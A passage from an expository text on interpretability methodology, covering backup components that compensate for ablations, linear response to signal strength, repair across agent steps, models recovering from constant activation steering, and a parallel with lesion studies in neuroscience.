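After removing the three main heads, Gong and colleagues also held the backup heads they had identified at their normal outputs, and the correct name's lead fell sharply. This is a cleaner test than removing the backup heads, because it keeps their ordinary contribution and blocks only their response to the removal of the main heads.

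Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that many are active all along. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and varied the signal from the one or two neurons that contributed most. Let λ be the strength of that signal, with 1 for normal, 0 for absent and −1 for reversed. The contribution E of a later component to the right answer then roughly follows a straight line:

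E = own + γλ

For example, if own is 1 and γ is −3, the component lowers the right answer's score by 2 in the intact model and raises it by 1 when the signal is absent. It follows the same rule in both cases, although it seems to have started compensating for the missing signal. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The study covers one kind of question and a single answer token, so it doesn't rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

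Setting an activation to zero may not remove its signal. Suppose an activation is 4 for true statements and 6 for false ones, so the neutral value is 5. Setting it to zero makes every statement look like an extreme case of a true one, five times as far from neutral as normal. If such an ablation fails, the researcher may have strengthened the signal instead of removing it.

### Repair over several steps

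An agent can also undo an edit in later steps. A memoryless network recomputes its activations from the next image, and the Sokoban network may have restored its old plan from squares that the researchers had not edited. Repeating the edit at every step prevents this kind of repair, but does not stop backup components from compensating within a step. Researchers can distinguish the two by editing the component with and without its backups, and testing each edit both once and at every step. If editing the component alone works only when repeated at every step, later recomputation probably undid the single edit. If a single edit works only when it includes the backups, the repair took place within the step.

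A constant edit to many components best prevents repair, but it is also the most likely to force abnormal behaviour. It therefore needs the strictest controls, including constant edits to other sets of components that disturb the network equally.

Even a constant edit doesn't always prevent recovery. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain something while steering them towards an unrelated topic at every token. With the edit still on, Llama-3.3-70B broke off in 3.8% of its responses with words such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. Recovery was most common at strengths just below the researchers' standard strength. Weak edits left little to correct, and very strong ones made the text repetitive.

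The text so far accounts for much of this recovery. An unsteered model given the beginning of an off-topic answer corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. But on-topic text explained only about half of the improvement after a correction. Some of the rest may depend on 26 features identified inside the model. Clamping these to zero reduced the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while clamping random features did not reduce it.

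### Damage that outlasts the edit

An activation edit can't damage the weights, but it can leave the carried state or the world in a condition the agent can't handle. An agent that still behaves strangely after the edit ends may have adopted a new goal or may just have a corrupted memory.

To find out, the researcher can release the edit and run two copies of the agent from the same state of the world. One copy keeps its memory, and the other receives a memory built by passing the same observations through the unedited network. If only the first copy performs badly, the damage is in the memory. If both do, the edit has probably left the agent in a difficult position, such as beside a box it has jammed against a wall. If the agent competently pursues the edited target after release, damage is an unlikely explanation.

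### A parallel from neuroscience

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) found that in rats and songbirds, temporarily silencing a brain area could abolish a learned skill that survived the area's permanent removal. *this week in neuroblunders optogenetics* (neurocritic, 2015) points out that removal was not entirely harmless, since some of the birds' first songs afterwards were severely degraded. In The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi explains that a sudden change to one part of the brain can also affect distant parts. The silenced area may therefore not have contained the skill, and silencing it may have disrupted other areas that did.

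The same can happen in an artificial network. Later layers learned to work with a component's normal output, so setting that output to zero gives them an input they never received in training. They may fail even if the component carries nothing the task requires. Replacing the output with natural values from another run disturbs the network less, though it can still create unnatural combinations of activations.

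A brain can recover from an injury by reorganising, but a network with fixed weights can't reorganise, so any improvement in an agent under a constant edit must come through the state it carries from step to step or through its environment.

A network retrained without the component is the closest counterpart to an animal that has recovered from a lesion. In the *MemJev* robot tests, for example, a model trained without a recurrent state did better than one whose state the researchers cleared at every decision.
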